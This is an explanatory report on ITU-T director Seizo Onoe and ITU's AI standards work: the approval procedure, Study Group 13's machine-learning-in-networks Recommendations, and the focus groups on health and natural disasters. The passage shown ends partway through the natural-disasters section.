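# Seizo Onoe and the AI standards work of ITU-T's study groups and focus groups

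## Seizo Onoe's office and how ITU-T makes a standard

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It began in 1865 to coordinate telegraph traffic, and 194 states now belong to it. One of its three sectors manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and another helps developing countries build networks. The third, ITU-T, writes technical standards on subjects such as optical networks, video coding, telephone numbering and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. ITU-T's secretariat, the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), is in Geneva, and ITU's member states elect the bureau's director every four years.

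Seizo Onoe, a Japanese engineer who spent four decades in the mobile industry, has been the director since January 2023. He joined Japan's public telephone corporation, NTT, in 1982 and moved to the mobile operator NTT DOCOMO when it was founded in 1992. He became DOCOMO's chief technology officer in 2012 and NTT's chief standardization strategist in 2021, according to *Candidate for the Director of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Bureau*, a campaign page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

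Onoe narrowly won his first election, in Bucharest in September 2022, with 93 of 179 valid votes, three more than a majority. A Tunisian department head from ITU-T's own staff received 65 and a German ministry official 21, according to the results sheet from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *国際電気通信連合（ITU）電気通信標準化局長選挙* (2022). Four years later he ran unopposed. Member states still voted, in Doha on 13 November 2026, but neither ITU nor the Japanese government published a vote count, according to the Japanese news report *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (日本時事新聞, 2026). His second term runs from January 2027 to December 2030. (The Secretary-General's new term starts on 1 January, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026).) This will be Onoe's last term because the rules allow only one re-election.

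### What the director can and cannot do

The director of TSB runs an office that supports negotiations among ITU-T's members. On the campaign page, Onoe lists more than 100 meetings a year, a reorganisation of the bureau, gatherings of company executives, and joint work with the two other large international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Onoe also claims credit there for "leading the development of international standards" in fields such as quantum technology and cybersecurity, but ITU's Convention, the treaty that sets out the duties of its elected officials, lets the director take part in technical meetings only as an adviser. The members write the drafts, and the director has no vote on them. The standards that Onoe tells audiences "we" have published are therefore mostly the work of companies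 and governments.

This makes credit hard to assign. The campaign page lists the "success of WTSA-24" first among Onoe's achievements. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) governs ITU-T and meets every four years. At the 2024 session in New Delhi, members agreed eight new resolutions and revised 44 old ones. In *国際標準化の動向*, a lecture to a Japanese audience, Onoe (2026) mentioned with some pleasure that several people had called it the most successful assembly yet, then attributed the result to the efforts of the staff and the members' willingness to agree. That seems the fairer description, because a director can prepare an assembly well or badly, but the members decide on the resolutions.

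Onoe does have the power to convene and to speak. The bureau can launch a summit, bring rival standards bodies together, and draw attention to a topic years before any standard on it exists. But even in this area, he inherited much of the AI programme. In 2017, ITU and its UN partners started AI for Good, the programme of summits and competitions where he gives most of his speeches on AI. The focus groups on health, natural disasters and autonomous driving also predate his term.

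### From a proposal to a Recommendation

ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. They are drafted by study groups, which are standing committees of members that each cover one field. There are currently ten, and ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, which the Secretary-General submitted to the ITU Council in March 2026, lists AI work by eight of them. The list includes a new Study Group 5 standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems and Study Group 12's work on predicting speech quality with machine learning. Study Group 13 handles machine learning inside networks. Study Group 21 shares JPEG AI, an image format that compresses pictures with a trained model, with ISO and IEC.

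Unlike a study group, a focus group is temporary, has one topic, and cannot approve anything. It explores a subject that is changing too fast, or involves too many outsiders, for a study group to start drafting at once. According to AI for Good's *AI/ML (Pre-)Standardization*, participation is free and open to all, and the results form "a basis for standardization work" in the study groups.

AI agents, programs that act for a user across many websites and services, need some way to prove who they are and on whose behalf they act. A company might, for example, want a common format for an agent's credentials. In July 2026, Onoe (2026) wrote in *AI for Good 2026* that ITU was launching a focus group on identity and trust frameworks for such agents. Study Group 17, the security group, is already developing standards on the same subject.

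An ITU-T standard starts with a written proposal, called a contribution. Only members can submit one to a study group. The members are governments, companies that pay an annual fee, and universities and research institutes that pay a smaller one. If the subject is ready to be standardized, the study group opens a work item at once, with a defined scope, an editor and a list of members who promise to contribute. If not, it can go to a focus group first, though many Recommendations skip that stage.

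In the focus group, the company works with people who could not have attended the study group's meeting, such as an independent researcher or a consumer organisation that has never paid ITU membership fees. Together they collect use cases, agree on vocabulary, look for gaps in existing standards and sometimes draft a specification. They produce a report, which does not have the status of a standard. The study group that receives it may adopt nearly all of the text, take only a couple of definitions, or not use it.

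After that, only ITU-T members, national delegates and invited experts can keep working on the text. The study group's editor turns the useful parts of the report into a draft, members send in amendments, and the group discusses them over several meetings until nobody sustains an objection.

Approval then takes one of two routes. Most technical texts take the faster one, set out in Recommendation A.8. Once the study group declares the draft mature, the bureau posts it for a four-week last call, during which states, companies and universities can comment. If no one makes a substantive comment, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If someone does, the editor tries to resolve the issue, and the text goes out for a second, shorter review or back to the study group. At the study group meeting, governments decide, and the text passes unless more than one member state present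 opposes it.

The slower route is for texts with policy or regulatory consequences, such as telephone numbering. The bureau formally consults all member states, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must support taking the text forward. The study group must then approve it with no state opposed. Members argue early about questions such as whether a credential format for AI agents is a technical or a regulatory matter, because the answer determines whether a single government can veto it.

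After approval, the bureau edits the text, numbers it and posts it on ITU's website for anyone to download. Work from the earlier focus group on machine learning for 5G networks has gone through this whole process, and Study Group 13 drew on the group's reports for its Recommendations.

ITU's binding rules concern radio. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) describes the Radio Regulations Board as interpreting "binding international treaty law". ITU-T Recommendations are voluntary unless someone else makes them binding. A regulator can write one into law, or an operator can require it in a tender, so that every supplier that wants the contract must comply. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure by requiring governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and suit the purpose. The most common reason to follow a Recommendation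 is compatibility, since a phone that doesn't support the agreed way of coding video, for example, can't play video coded that way.

### Onoe's account of standards

Onoe's general theory of why this work matters has changed little from speech to speech. He explains it most fully in two short addresses at the AI for Good summits. The transcripts of both are machine-made and contain errors (the UN's Pact for the Future appears as the "PAC for the Future"), so individual words may be wrong.

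On 31 May 2024, in Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping a safe and sustainable AI-driven future* (2024), Onoe described standards as a "voluntary commitment to new ways of working together". He argued that people who write a standard together come to trust each other, which gives them the confidence to keep innovating and investing. On 11 July 2025 he used more commercial language, telling the summit that standards "are global business deals", according to Digital Watch's transcript, *The role of standards in shaping an AI-driven future* (2025). He said they represent an industry's consensus on the way forward and reinforce partnership between public and private bodies. Standards had done this for "multi-billion-dollar industries like networking and multimedia", he said, and must now do it for AI.

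In both speeches, Onoe says that standards can do this only if the process behind them is inclusive and transparent, and gives an assurance that at ITU all participants' voices are heard and every step is decided by consensus. Almost the same sentences appear under Onoe's name in the foreword to a summit report from ITU (2025), so this part does not depend on the transcripts.

The argument is roughly that a company will not spend heavily on a technology if it fears that half the market will build something incompatible. A shared specification removes that fear, but only if the companies and governments that matter have agreed to it, and they agree more readily to a text they helped write. The open, slow, consensual procedure therefore gives companies the confidence to invest.

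The business-deal argument is persuasive for networks and video, where history supports it, but it is less clear how far it applies to AI. In networking and multimedia, one firm's product is useless unless it works with another's, so each firm has its own reason to comply. Firms have the same reason to adopt a shared image format or a credential for AI agents. But a developer that ignores a method for measuring an AI system's environmental impact loses nothing until a customer or a regulator asks for the figures. Onoe's *Standards capture consensus on technologies for a better world* defines standards as a common understanding of how to build technologies, use them, interconnect them or "keep them safe and sustainable". That definition covers both kinds of standard, though the business-deal argument fits those for interconnection best.

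"Deal" is also a slightly too strong word, because it implies that the parties owe something afterwards. Firms do trade concessions over whose method goes into the text, but a company that helped write a Recommendation is free to ignore it.

Whether every voice is heard depends on the stage. In July 2025 Onoe told an audience from government, industry, academia and civil society that all of them can "drive our standards work with your contributions and consensus decision", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Bridging the AI innovation gap* (2025). This is almost literally true in a focus group, but in a study group it is true only of members, and in a dispute at the last step, only of states. These limits aren't hidden, and an intergovernmental body could hardly work without them, but a civil society group that took the invitation at face value might be surprised by how early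 its part ends.

The best-known written version is *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world* (Onoe, 2024). It is a signed article with no questions in it, although AI for Good presents it as an interview with ITU News. Onoe wrote it for World Standards Day, 14 October 2024, as delegates gathered in New Delhi for the assembly. He begins with the need to govern AI responsibly "in the best interests of everyone, everywhere", asks for global investment in AI standards work, and urges organisations that do not yet contribute to join. He does not mention business deals. The article addresses potential members or donors, which may explain the difference in tone.

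The article also announced a second International AI Standards Summit for 2025, which took place in Seoul that December. It said that ITU, ISO and IEC were building a database of AI standards, which Onoe introduced at the July 2025 summit as the AI Standards Exchange Database. By March 2026 it listed over 800 standards and technical publications from those three bodies and the engineers' association IEEE. Onoe reported that by July 2026 it also covered the Internet Engineering Task Force, the European institute ETSI and the Korean association TTA. The database is a catalogue that helps companies check whether a standard already exists, which is useful when seven organisations publish on the same subject, but a listing gives a document no extra authority.

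### Counting AI standards

In the May 2024 speech Onoe said that ITU had published over 100 standards on AI and had around 120 under development. In March 2026 ITU gave a figure of over 470, but this does not represent a fourfold rise in under two years.

Onoe's "over 100" counted only finished standards. The figure of 470 counts both finished and unfinished items, so the nearest equivalent from 2024 is about 220, the sum of Onoe's two numbers. Even these totals are not comparable, because the later one covers "AI standards and related publications". ITU does not define "related publications". The term could include technical reports and focus group papers, which no study group approved as standards. The scope may also have widened, since Onoe was describing ITU's standardization work, while the 2026 report covers AI activities across the whole organisation, including the radio sector.

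The activity has very probably grown, but the 2026 total doesn't show how many AI Recommendations are in force or how many appeared during Onoe's first term. The same report mentions "more than 150 AI-related Recommendations" in its entry on Study Group 21, without making clear whether all of them are that group's or how many are complete. "AI-related" is also a broad term that could cover both a video coding standard with one learned component and a security framework for AI agents.

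The 800 entries in the exchange database are the combined output of several organisations. Adding ITU's 470 to them would count many documents twice, and the database might already list a joint text like JPEG AI under more than one publisher.

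## Study Group 13's standards for machine learning in networks

Mobile operators must constantly adjust their networks because traffic keeps shifting. It moves from offices to suburbs every evening, and a football match can fill a quiet cell (the area that one base station covers) within an hour. Engineers handle much of this with fixed rules and manual tuning, but a national network has too many cells and settings for people to watch minute by minute. Machine learning can forecast the load on a cell or trace a burst of alarms to its cause. Study Group 13 has collected more than 30 such uses, according to Kafle's *Network control with AI/ML*, a 2020 presentation from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology.

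A standard is useful because operators usually buy equipment from several makers. Predicting where a customer's phone will be in ten minutes, for example, may require antenna measurements from the radio equipment and data-use records from deeper in the network. If different companies built the two systems, the formats probably differ. The operator then has to pay someone to connect them, and pay again when it replaces either one.

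Recommendation Y.3172 gives all of these companies one design to work from. ITU approved it on 22 June 2019 by the faster route, according to *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (ITU, 2019). (IMT-2020 is ITU's name for 5G.) ITU (2019) lists it as the first deliverable of the Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G. That group ran from January 2018 to July 2020 and approved ten specifications (ITU, 2020). Onoe became director two and a half years after it closed, so this groundwork predates his term.

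### From an operator's request to a change in the network

Y.3172 describes a machine learning application as a pipeline, a chain of functions that starts by taking in data and ends by changing something in the network. The focus group set out the design five months before the Recommendation, in ITU's *Unified architecture for machine learning in 5G and future networks* (2019).

Suppose that a cell beside a stadium shares a pool of capacity with two neighbouring cells, and each normally gets enough for 1,000 megabits per second. The operator would like the stadium cell to have more whenever a crowd is on its way. (The figures are only an illustration.)

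The operator first writes an intent, a machine-readable statement of the use case. It specifies the data sources, the places to look for a model, the equipment that should receive the result, and the limits on time and computing resources, but not how to do this on a particular maker's equipment. The time limit affects where the model can run. The focus group allowed 50 to 100 microseconds for radio tasks such as steering a beam, 10 milliseconds to a few seconds for core network tasks, and minutes, hours or days for management tasks such as spotting anomalies. A model that steers a beam has to run close to the antenna, while one that forecasts load an hour ahead can run in a distant data centre.

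Software called the machine learning function orchestrator reads the intent, selects a model, works out where each function should run and links them together. The pipeline has seven functions:

1. The source produces the data. Here it is the base station, which counts connected phones and traffic.
2. The collector gathers the data, and can configure what the source reports.
3. The pre-processor cleans and combines the data, for example by turning raw counts into five-minute averages.
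4. The model makes the prediction, which in this case is that the stadium cell will need 1,300 megabits per second in an hour's time.
5. The policy function applies the operator's safeguards. The focus group's example was a rule that allows major upgrades only at night or when traffic is low. Here the rule is that no neighbour may give up more than 200 megabits, so the pipeline can take 150 from each.
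6. The distributor identifies which equipment has to act, and sends the result to all three base stations.
7. The sink is the equipment that acts. The base stations change their shares of the pool.

Ideally, only the source and the sink, the two ends of the pipeline, depend on a particular maker's equipment. An operator that replaces its base stations then has to rework those two but can keep the five functions between them, which is the main commercial argument for a shared design. An outside company could also submit its own intent. The focus group imagined a calling service such as Skype running a pipeline that adjusts the network to improve its calls.

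The stadium pipeline could fail if demand differs from the forecast. If the organisers postpone the match, the neighbouring cells give up 300 megabits unnecessarily. If the crowd needs 1,600, the stadium cell is 300 short, and even a perfect forecast would have left it 200 short because of the policy limit.

The data can also understate demand, because a full cell rejects some traffic and its counters record only what it carried. A model trained on those counts will predict about 1,000 megabits for every match day, the cell's old limit, even if people tried to send much more.

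Pipelines can also conflict even when each works correctly by its own measure. The operator might run another pipeline that saves electricity by shrinking lightly used cells, and it could shrink a neighbouring cell just as the stadium pipeline borrows from it.

### Trying a model in the sandbox

Operators were apprehensive about putting machine learning straight into live networks, as ITU acknowledged when the focus group closed. Y.3172 therefore includes a sandbox, an isolated environment for training and testing models. Study Group 13 worked out the details in a later Recommendation, Y.3181, and consented to its text (that is, declared it ready for last call) in July 2022, also before Onoe's tenure. That text, *Architectural framework for Machine Learning Sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022), assumes that a network's performance will unavoidably drop for a while after a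 model is deployed, even if the model improves it in the long term.

A sandbox can be a real test network or a simulator, and it can mix live data with simulated data. An operator can use a simulator to try events that have not happened yet, such as two big matches on one evening. Y.3181 also requires a sandbox to test several pipelines at once and measure their combined effect, which should expose the clash with the electricity-saving pipeline.

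Whether the sandbox would expose the other failures depends on how closely it resembles the real network, and Y.3181 is weaker on this point. Under ITU's drafting conventions, a product must meet every point marked "required" before its maker can claim conformance, but can skip anything marked "recommended". The 2022 text requires checks that the simulated network is operating correctly, but only recommends considering the quality of the simulated data, including its similarity to the live network. A supplier could therefore sell a conforming sandbox whose traffic is not much like the buyer's.

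A model that passes every test can also become less accurate as people's habits change. Researchers at Kafle's institute studied a problem similar to the stadium one. They predicted how much processor capacity a piece of network software would need and allocated 20 per cent more than the prediction. Kafle reports that they retrained one set of models every 15 days on a month of traffic from the whole network, and another set as soon as accuracy fell, on the past week's traffic at each server. Using both sets, they allocated too much or too little capacity over 45 per cent less often than with standard forecasting methods. A gain this large suggests that retraining matters about as much as the choice of model.

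Y.3172's orchestrator is designed to detect this kind of decline. The focus group required the orchestrator to monitor models, but only recommended that it choose a new model when performance drops below a set threshold. Study Group 11 has since written a separate monitoring standard, Q.4081, approved in January 2026, which covers performance, reliability and long-term accuracy, according to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*.

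### Grading networks, handling data and sharing models

Three companion Recommendations followed in 2020, all with roots in the focus group.

Y.3173 grades how far a network runs itself, using the levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE as a reference. It splits the work of running a network into five activities. One of these, demand mapping, means turning what the operator wants into settings the network can apply. The table follows Kafle's summary. "Shared" means people define the rules and the system then decides and acts on them.

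| Level | Action | Data collection | Analysis | Decision | Demand mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual operation | People | People | People | People | People |
| L1, assisted operation | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| L2, preliminary intelligence | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| L3, intermediate intelligence | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
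| L4, advanced intelligence | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| L5, full intelligence | System | System | System | System | System |

An operator can use the scale to plan purchases, or to ask two suppliers the same question. But the scale measures how much of the work people have handed over, so "intelligence" is a misleading name. A network that runs without human help but misjudges every match day would score higher than one that a good engineer runs well. Study Group 13 has since worked on measuring results. In November 2025 it consented to Y.3063, on measuring the effectiveness of autonomous networks, and Y.3064, on managing the knowledge they use, according to ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2025). ITU-T had a focus group on autonomous networks before Onoe took office.

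Y.3174 deals with the mismatched formats that make machine learning expensive in a network with several suppliers. Its 56 requirements cover collecting data, processing it and delivering the results. A data broker sits between the pipeline and the network. The pipeline uses one generic interface, and the broker handles the interfaces specific to each kind of equipment. If the stadium's operator changes supplier, someone has to write an interface for the new equipment, but the model should not be affected. A common format is of little use without data, and in November 2025 the study group also agreed its first inventory of datasets for machine learning in networks.

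Y.3176 covers marketplaces, where an operator can find models that someone else has trained. Each model has a standard description that includes its author, version, licence, inputs and outputs, and the software it needs to run. The orchestrator can compare this description with the operator's intent and send a suitable model to the sandbox. The description can also record how the model performed in an earlier test or live network. These results help a buyer, but the model still needs testing in the sandbox, because a forecasting model trained on data from one city's stadium could do badly in another city.

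### The work of Onoe's first term

Onoe opened the study group's October 2025 meeting in Tashkent by telling delegates that AI was evolving very fast and that ITU was moving fast to keep pace. ITU counted 297 written contributions at the meeting, with 3,620 pages of proposals, and members opened 45 new work items.

Individual standards can still take a long time. The focus group handed over a specification for the orchestrator in July 2020, but the Recommendation on the same subject, Y.3187, was not approved until 13 September 2024, according to ITU's *Architectural Framework for Machine learning function orchestrator in future networks including IMT-2020* (2024). Formal approval accounted for little of that delay, since it came only seven weeks after the study group's consent.

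The main new effort is on AI-native networks, which roughly means networks designed around AI from the start. A focus group on them began in July 2024. In December 2024, Onoe hosted a roundtable of company executives with a session on AI-native networking, where Nokia and Turkcell spoke, according to Yamamoto's *Report on the ITU-T CxO Roundtable 2024*. In April 2025, he gave opening remarks when the focus group first met in person, in Istanbul, as 6GWorld reported.

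Yamamoto, who heads the standardization office at NTT, Onoe's former employer, says a Study Group 13 work item on low-latency, energy-efficient networks grew out of a statement that executives issued at the 2023 roundtable. The study group's members opened the work item in July 2024 and consented to the resulting text, Y.3335, two years later.

The AI-native focus group has not yet produced a Recommendation. In late 2025 Study Group 13 extended the group by a year, to November 2026, so that it could finish its vocabulary, use cases, architecture and gap analysis. The terminology team held nineteen meetings on what "AI-native" means, according to ITU, and Study Group 13 plans to complete a technical report on the question in early 2027. In May 2026 the focus group forwarded a report on its trial projects, ITU's *AI Native Network Proof of Concepts* (2026). In August it was still circulating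 revised drafts of other texts, according to ITU's *LS/i on revised FG-AINN Draft Deliverables* (2026).

Work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. An agent that manages radio cells might need to negotiate with one that manages the core network, and if different companies built them, they need a common way to exchange messages. At its June–July 2026 meeting the study group agreed a technical report on communication networks for agents, according to ITU's *Last meeting results on Recommendations, Supplements and technical reports* (2026). Like a focus group's report, it is not a standard. The rest was still in preparation that summer:

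- A roadmap of standards for collaboration between agents, begun in late 2025, had a target date of November 2026.
- A Recommendation on vocabulary existed as a draft, ITU's *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* (2026).
- Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile were among those proposing a new work item, ITU's *Requirements and framework of AI-agent communication in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* (2026).

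ETSI's *Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agents Based Core Network* (2025) had already come out by then, so some overlap seems likely.

Of that meeting's texts on AI in general, Y.3262 is the closest to a finished standard. It is an overview of trust in networks and services that use AI. The members consented to it, and its last call began on 16 July.

The study group is also developing a benchmarking framework for generative AI in telecoms. This could help operators choose between models, because a general test of a language model does not show whether it can diagnose a network fault. ITU described the framework as "ongoing" in March 2026, and it does not appear among the texts that the study group approved, consented to or agreed that summer.

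Study Group 13 keeps track of this work in roadmaps, which list existing standards and gaps. Its AI standards roadmap of November 2022, from just before Onoe's term, covers ITU's own groups and outside bodies such as IEEE and the web consortium W3C, according to its contents page. In November 2025 the members agreed a newer roadmap for machine learning, along with a glossary whose publication had to wait for a copyright settlement with ISO and IEC.

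### Competitions and evidence of use

ITU's machine learning challenges are competitions in which students and professionals build models for practical problems. The first began in 2020, before Onoe's term, and was about applying ITU's machine learning architecture in 5G networks. The bureau ran it, and several hundred people had signed up by August. ITU now reports thousands of participants and lists the competitions under "skills and capacity", and Onoe presents them the same way. In one task, hosted by the Irish college LYIT, entrants worked on the orchestrator from Y.3172. They learn the design by building part of it, and ITU gets people to try out its specifications. The entries are still far from being products that an operator would trust to serve its customers.

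Researchers have also used the framework. *A Flexible Machine Learning-Aware Architecture for Future WLANs* (2019) adapted it to Wi-Fi, and *Usage of Network Simulators in Machine-Learning-Assisted 5G/6G Networks* (2020) proposed using network simulators as the sandbox. *Towards autonomic orchestration of machine learning pipelines in future networks* (2021) used it as the basis for a system whose orchestrator deploys a pipeline when it receives an intent.

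In July 2024 Onoe told the study group that its standards were helping people "navigate new frontiers with greater confidence and certainty", with machine learning as a prime example, according to ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2024). The research partly supports this, since the framework gave engineers a shared vocabulary and a starting design. China Mobile, Rakuten Mobile, Turkcell, Huawei and ZTE all supported extending the AI-native focus group, so they think the work is worth their staff's time, but that doesn't show that any of them runs a live network on Y.3172.

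Commercial use would be hard to recognise anyway. Kafle explained in 2020 that ITU-T mainly standardises requirements, frameworks and architectures, while other organisations, such as ETSI and the mobile standards body 3GPP, develop the detailed functions and interfaces. The 2022 sandbox text goes further and specifies the fields in some messages. For most of the pipeline, though, Y.3172 leaves the exact interfaces to others, so two manufacturers could both follow it and still build products that don't connect. An operator that wants equipment to work together will therefore probably write the 3GPP specification into its contract, even if that specification draws on ideas from ITU.

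## The focus groups on health, natural disasters and autonomous driving

The focus group on machine learning could give its reports to a study group whose members build and run networks. The focus groups on health, natural disasters and autonomous driving worked on subjects where ITU has much less authority. Health regulators decide which diagnostic software a hospital may use, weather services issue flood warnings, and transport regulators approve vehicles. The focus groups' reports could have an effect only if ITU-T turned them into Recommendations, or if a regulator or weather service adopted and applied them as official guidance.

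### Health: a test on hidden data

ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran the health group from July 2018 to 30 September 2023, according to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, so only its last nine months fell within Onoe's term. Its task was to develop a standard way to evaluate AI used for diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. Its goals included producing open benchmarks (fixed tasks, data and scoring rules) "targeted to become international standards", according to StandICT.eu's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*.

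A developer's own accuracy figure is hard to interpret. One company may test its software on sharp photographs from a specialist clinic and another on blurred ones from a mobile screening van, so 95 per cent for the first could be worse than 90 per cent for the second. Developers who repeatedly test on the same images also tend to tune their software to them, often unintentionally.

The group therefore wanted all models for a given medical task to be evaluated on the same test. Each of 24 topic groups covered one area of medicine and described its task in a document that followed a common template. The tuberculosis group, for example, covered software that looks for the disease in chest X-rays, and proposed data requirements and performance measures for it, according to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the focus group's final report. The topic groups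 also applied general advice from seven working groups on matters such as ethics, data and clinical evaluation.

The scheme centred on a hidden test set for each task, as ITU's *Data requirements* (2023) explains. A developer trains a model on other data and submits it to an assessment platform, which runs it on the hidden cases and scores it. ITU (2023) set out this sequence in its test specification. Since developers never see the cases, they cannot tune a model to them. But someone has to collect the cases, get doctors to label them and keep them secret. A test set from one hospital could also be a poor guide to how the software will perform in another.

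### The trial audit of 2020

In *ML4H Auditing* (2020), Oala, Fehr and colleagues tried the group's procedure on three medical models. Oala chaired the working group on assessment methods, so insiders were testing their own framework. They chose models whose developers could share both the model and its test data. Each developer filled in a questionnaire, which took half an hour to two hours. Test engineers then checked whether the model made more mistakes for some groups of patients, distorted its inputs to see when it failed, and examined which features influenced its answers.

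The first model screened photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Its developers wanted to detect the disease early, but the model only sorted images into normal and diseased, and the engineers pointed out that this is a different task. In the test data, the recorded duration of diabetes was zero years in 63.4 per cent of cases, and nobody could tell whether those people had diabetes. The model missed the disease most often in people aged 70 and over, possibly because the data contained too few of them.

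The distortion test gave more worrying results than the audit's wording suggests. The model's error rate was 22 per cent on clean images. Across three strengths of each distortion, the published error rates average about 49 per cent for changes in brightness and 91 per cent for random noise. Oala and colleagues described the model as highly robust to brightness, which is true only in comparison with the other distortions. Clinics differ in their cameras and lighting, so twice as many errors would matter to a buyer.

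The second model used brain measurements, age and gender to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy older adults. Its developers had left out 1,472 of the 2,254 people in the two datasets they shared, mostly or entirely because those people had mild cognitive impairment or another intermediate diagnosis. The developers had not mentioned this in the questionnaire, although these are the people with whom a doctor would most want help. They had also kept no separate test data, so the engineers retrained the model on 586 people and tested it on the remaining 196. It missed 15 per cent of Alzheimer's cases in one dataset and 31 per cent in the other. It also missed half of the cases among people in their fifties, but that age group had only seven people, so this figure means very little.

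The third model classified white blood cells to help diagnose leukaemia. It withstood most distortions, though some made it more confident in its wrong answers. The engineers could not check it for bias because the images came without information about the patients.

The audit found faults, and the questionnaire, which needed the fewest resources of any part of the procedure, led to some of the most useful questions. But the audit did not try out the test on hidden data, because the developers supplied the test cases. It also did not cover clinical trials or how well the models would work elsewhere. Some of the standard distortions, such as simulated frost on a retinal photograph, made little medical sense.

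### Why the hidden exam did not take place

The topic group on symptom checkers came fairly close to a working benchmark. These apps ask about a user's complaints and suggest what to do next. The group had 22 companies and nine individual contributors. The companies' commercial products could not read each other's test cases, so the companies built simplified "toy" systems for an artificial set of conditions that cause abdominal pain. ITU's *Topic group "Symptom Assessment"* (2023) gives the scores. Its column for first guesses appears to show how often a system ranked the correct condition first.

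| Toy system | First guess | Among first three | Correct advice on urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, version 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Infermedica | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Healthily | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Random answers | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

These numbers show that one platform could score competitors on the same cases, and that advice on urgency could distinguish two systems with identical first-guess scores, but they don't measure the performance of the companies' real apps. A later version of Ada's toy system scored 0.79 on first guesses, but only 0.56 in a variant that used FHIR, a common format for exchanging health records. Information was probably lost in the conversion to FHIR, since the group named encoding cases as its main difficulty.

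The companies concluded that they could specify the benchmark but "must not run it". A neutral organisation had to collect the data and run the benchmark, and the companies hoped that WHO or the group's successor would do so.

Other topic groups had similar trouble. When the eye-disease group wrote up its work, it had begun setting up a benchmark for diabetic retinopathy but still needed a hidden test set, according to ITU. The group on disease outbreaks planned to predict diarrhoeal disease in eThekwini, South Africa, from health, weather and water data. It was still simulating data when it submitted its document, and had no legal clearance to share them.

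A large British test suggests that the idea was sound. Researchers ran eight commercial systems on records from 202,886 visits to a diabetic eye-screening programme in London, and the vendors had no access to the patient data or the correct answers. The systems scored between 83.7 and 98.7 per cent at detecting disease that might need treatment, according to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*. That spread would matter to a hospital choosing between them. The researchers had invited 25 companies, though, so those with weaker products may have declined. They also had years of labelled images from a health service, which the focus group lacked.

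### WHO's guidance and the health group's successor

The health group had more success with advice than with benchmarks. Its ethics working group deliberated for eighteen months on *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, according to the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI (2021). WHO issued the text in 2021, before Onoe's term. It sets out six principles, including protecting human autonomy and making clear who is accountable when something goes wrong.

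In October 2023 WHO published *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, which came from the group's work on regulation. It discusses documentation, risk management, data quality, privacy, cooperation between regulators and developers, and whether a product has been validated for its intended use. The retinopathy model fell short on that last point. According to ITU's summary, the publication is "not intended as a guidance, as a regulatory framework, or policy", though people commonly call it guidance. Companies therefore cannot claim to comply with it, although regulators can use its ideas when drafting rules.

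The focus group completed 36 deliverables, fewer than it had planned, and sent them to Study Group 16, whose work on AI for health is now with Study Group 21. It also developed software for running audits and producing report cards, with help from more than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals. The topic groups on falsified medicines and on predicting diabetes ended with their work archived.

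In his foreword to the final report, which ITU published, Onoe credits the group with a framework for making sure that AI used in health care is "safe, effective, and ethical". No framework can ensure that, especially one whose central exam still lacked data. The executive summary is more measured, calling the framework a solid starting point and the work "far from complete". It adds that the group did not address large language models. Onoe describes the publications as a blueprint for future standards, which implies that most of the standards did not yet exist.

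In July 2023, ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health to continue the work. The initiative plans to help 12 to 18 countries introduce AI programmes in a first phase, according to ITU. A steering committee with three representatives from each agency takes the final decisions.

The initiative's clearest product so far is a technical brief on AI in traditional medicine, presented in July 2025. WHO's traditional medicine centre based it on a literature review and on advice from experts in the old focus group, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025). ITU (2025) told a UN commission that the initiative had restructured itself and adopted a roadmap by that November. This is a modest record for two years. ITU has not announced that anyone is running the neutral exam that the symptom-checker companies asked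 for.

### Natural disasters: from a river gauge to a warning

The group on natural disasters began in December 2020, with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as partners, and was still at work when Onoe took office. It studied how AI could help at three stages: collecting data, modelling a hazard and communicating a warning. The group collected examples and wrote reports on good practice at these stages. A river flood shows why it makes sense to consider the stages together.

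The data come from river-level gauges, rainfall radar and satellite images. A model needs years of these records to learn how rain in the hills becomes high water in a town downstream. Severe floods matter most, but their records are often the worst, because these floods are rare and sometimes wash the gauges away. The peak may then be missing from the training data.

Suppose the model gives a 60 per cent chance that the river will top the town's flood wall in nine hours. The forecasting office has to decide whether that is enough to wake everybody up. If it waits for 80 per cent, it will miss some floods or warn people too late. If it acts at 30 per cent, it will cause more false alarms, and people who have left home twice for nothing may stay put the third time. A more accurate model makes this choice easier, but the office cannot choose a threshold from the model's score for predicting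 water levels alone.

The office then writes the warning in the Common Alerting Protocol, a format with separate fields for the urgency, severity and certainty of the danger, the area affected and what people should do. Phone networks, sirens and broadcasters can use the same message. ITU-T adopted the protocol as a Recommendation in 2007, long before the focus group existed. It is the best-established ITU standard in this chain, and it does not involve AI. Participants at the 2025 AI for Good summit were still urging more countries to use it.

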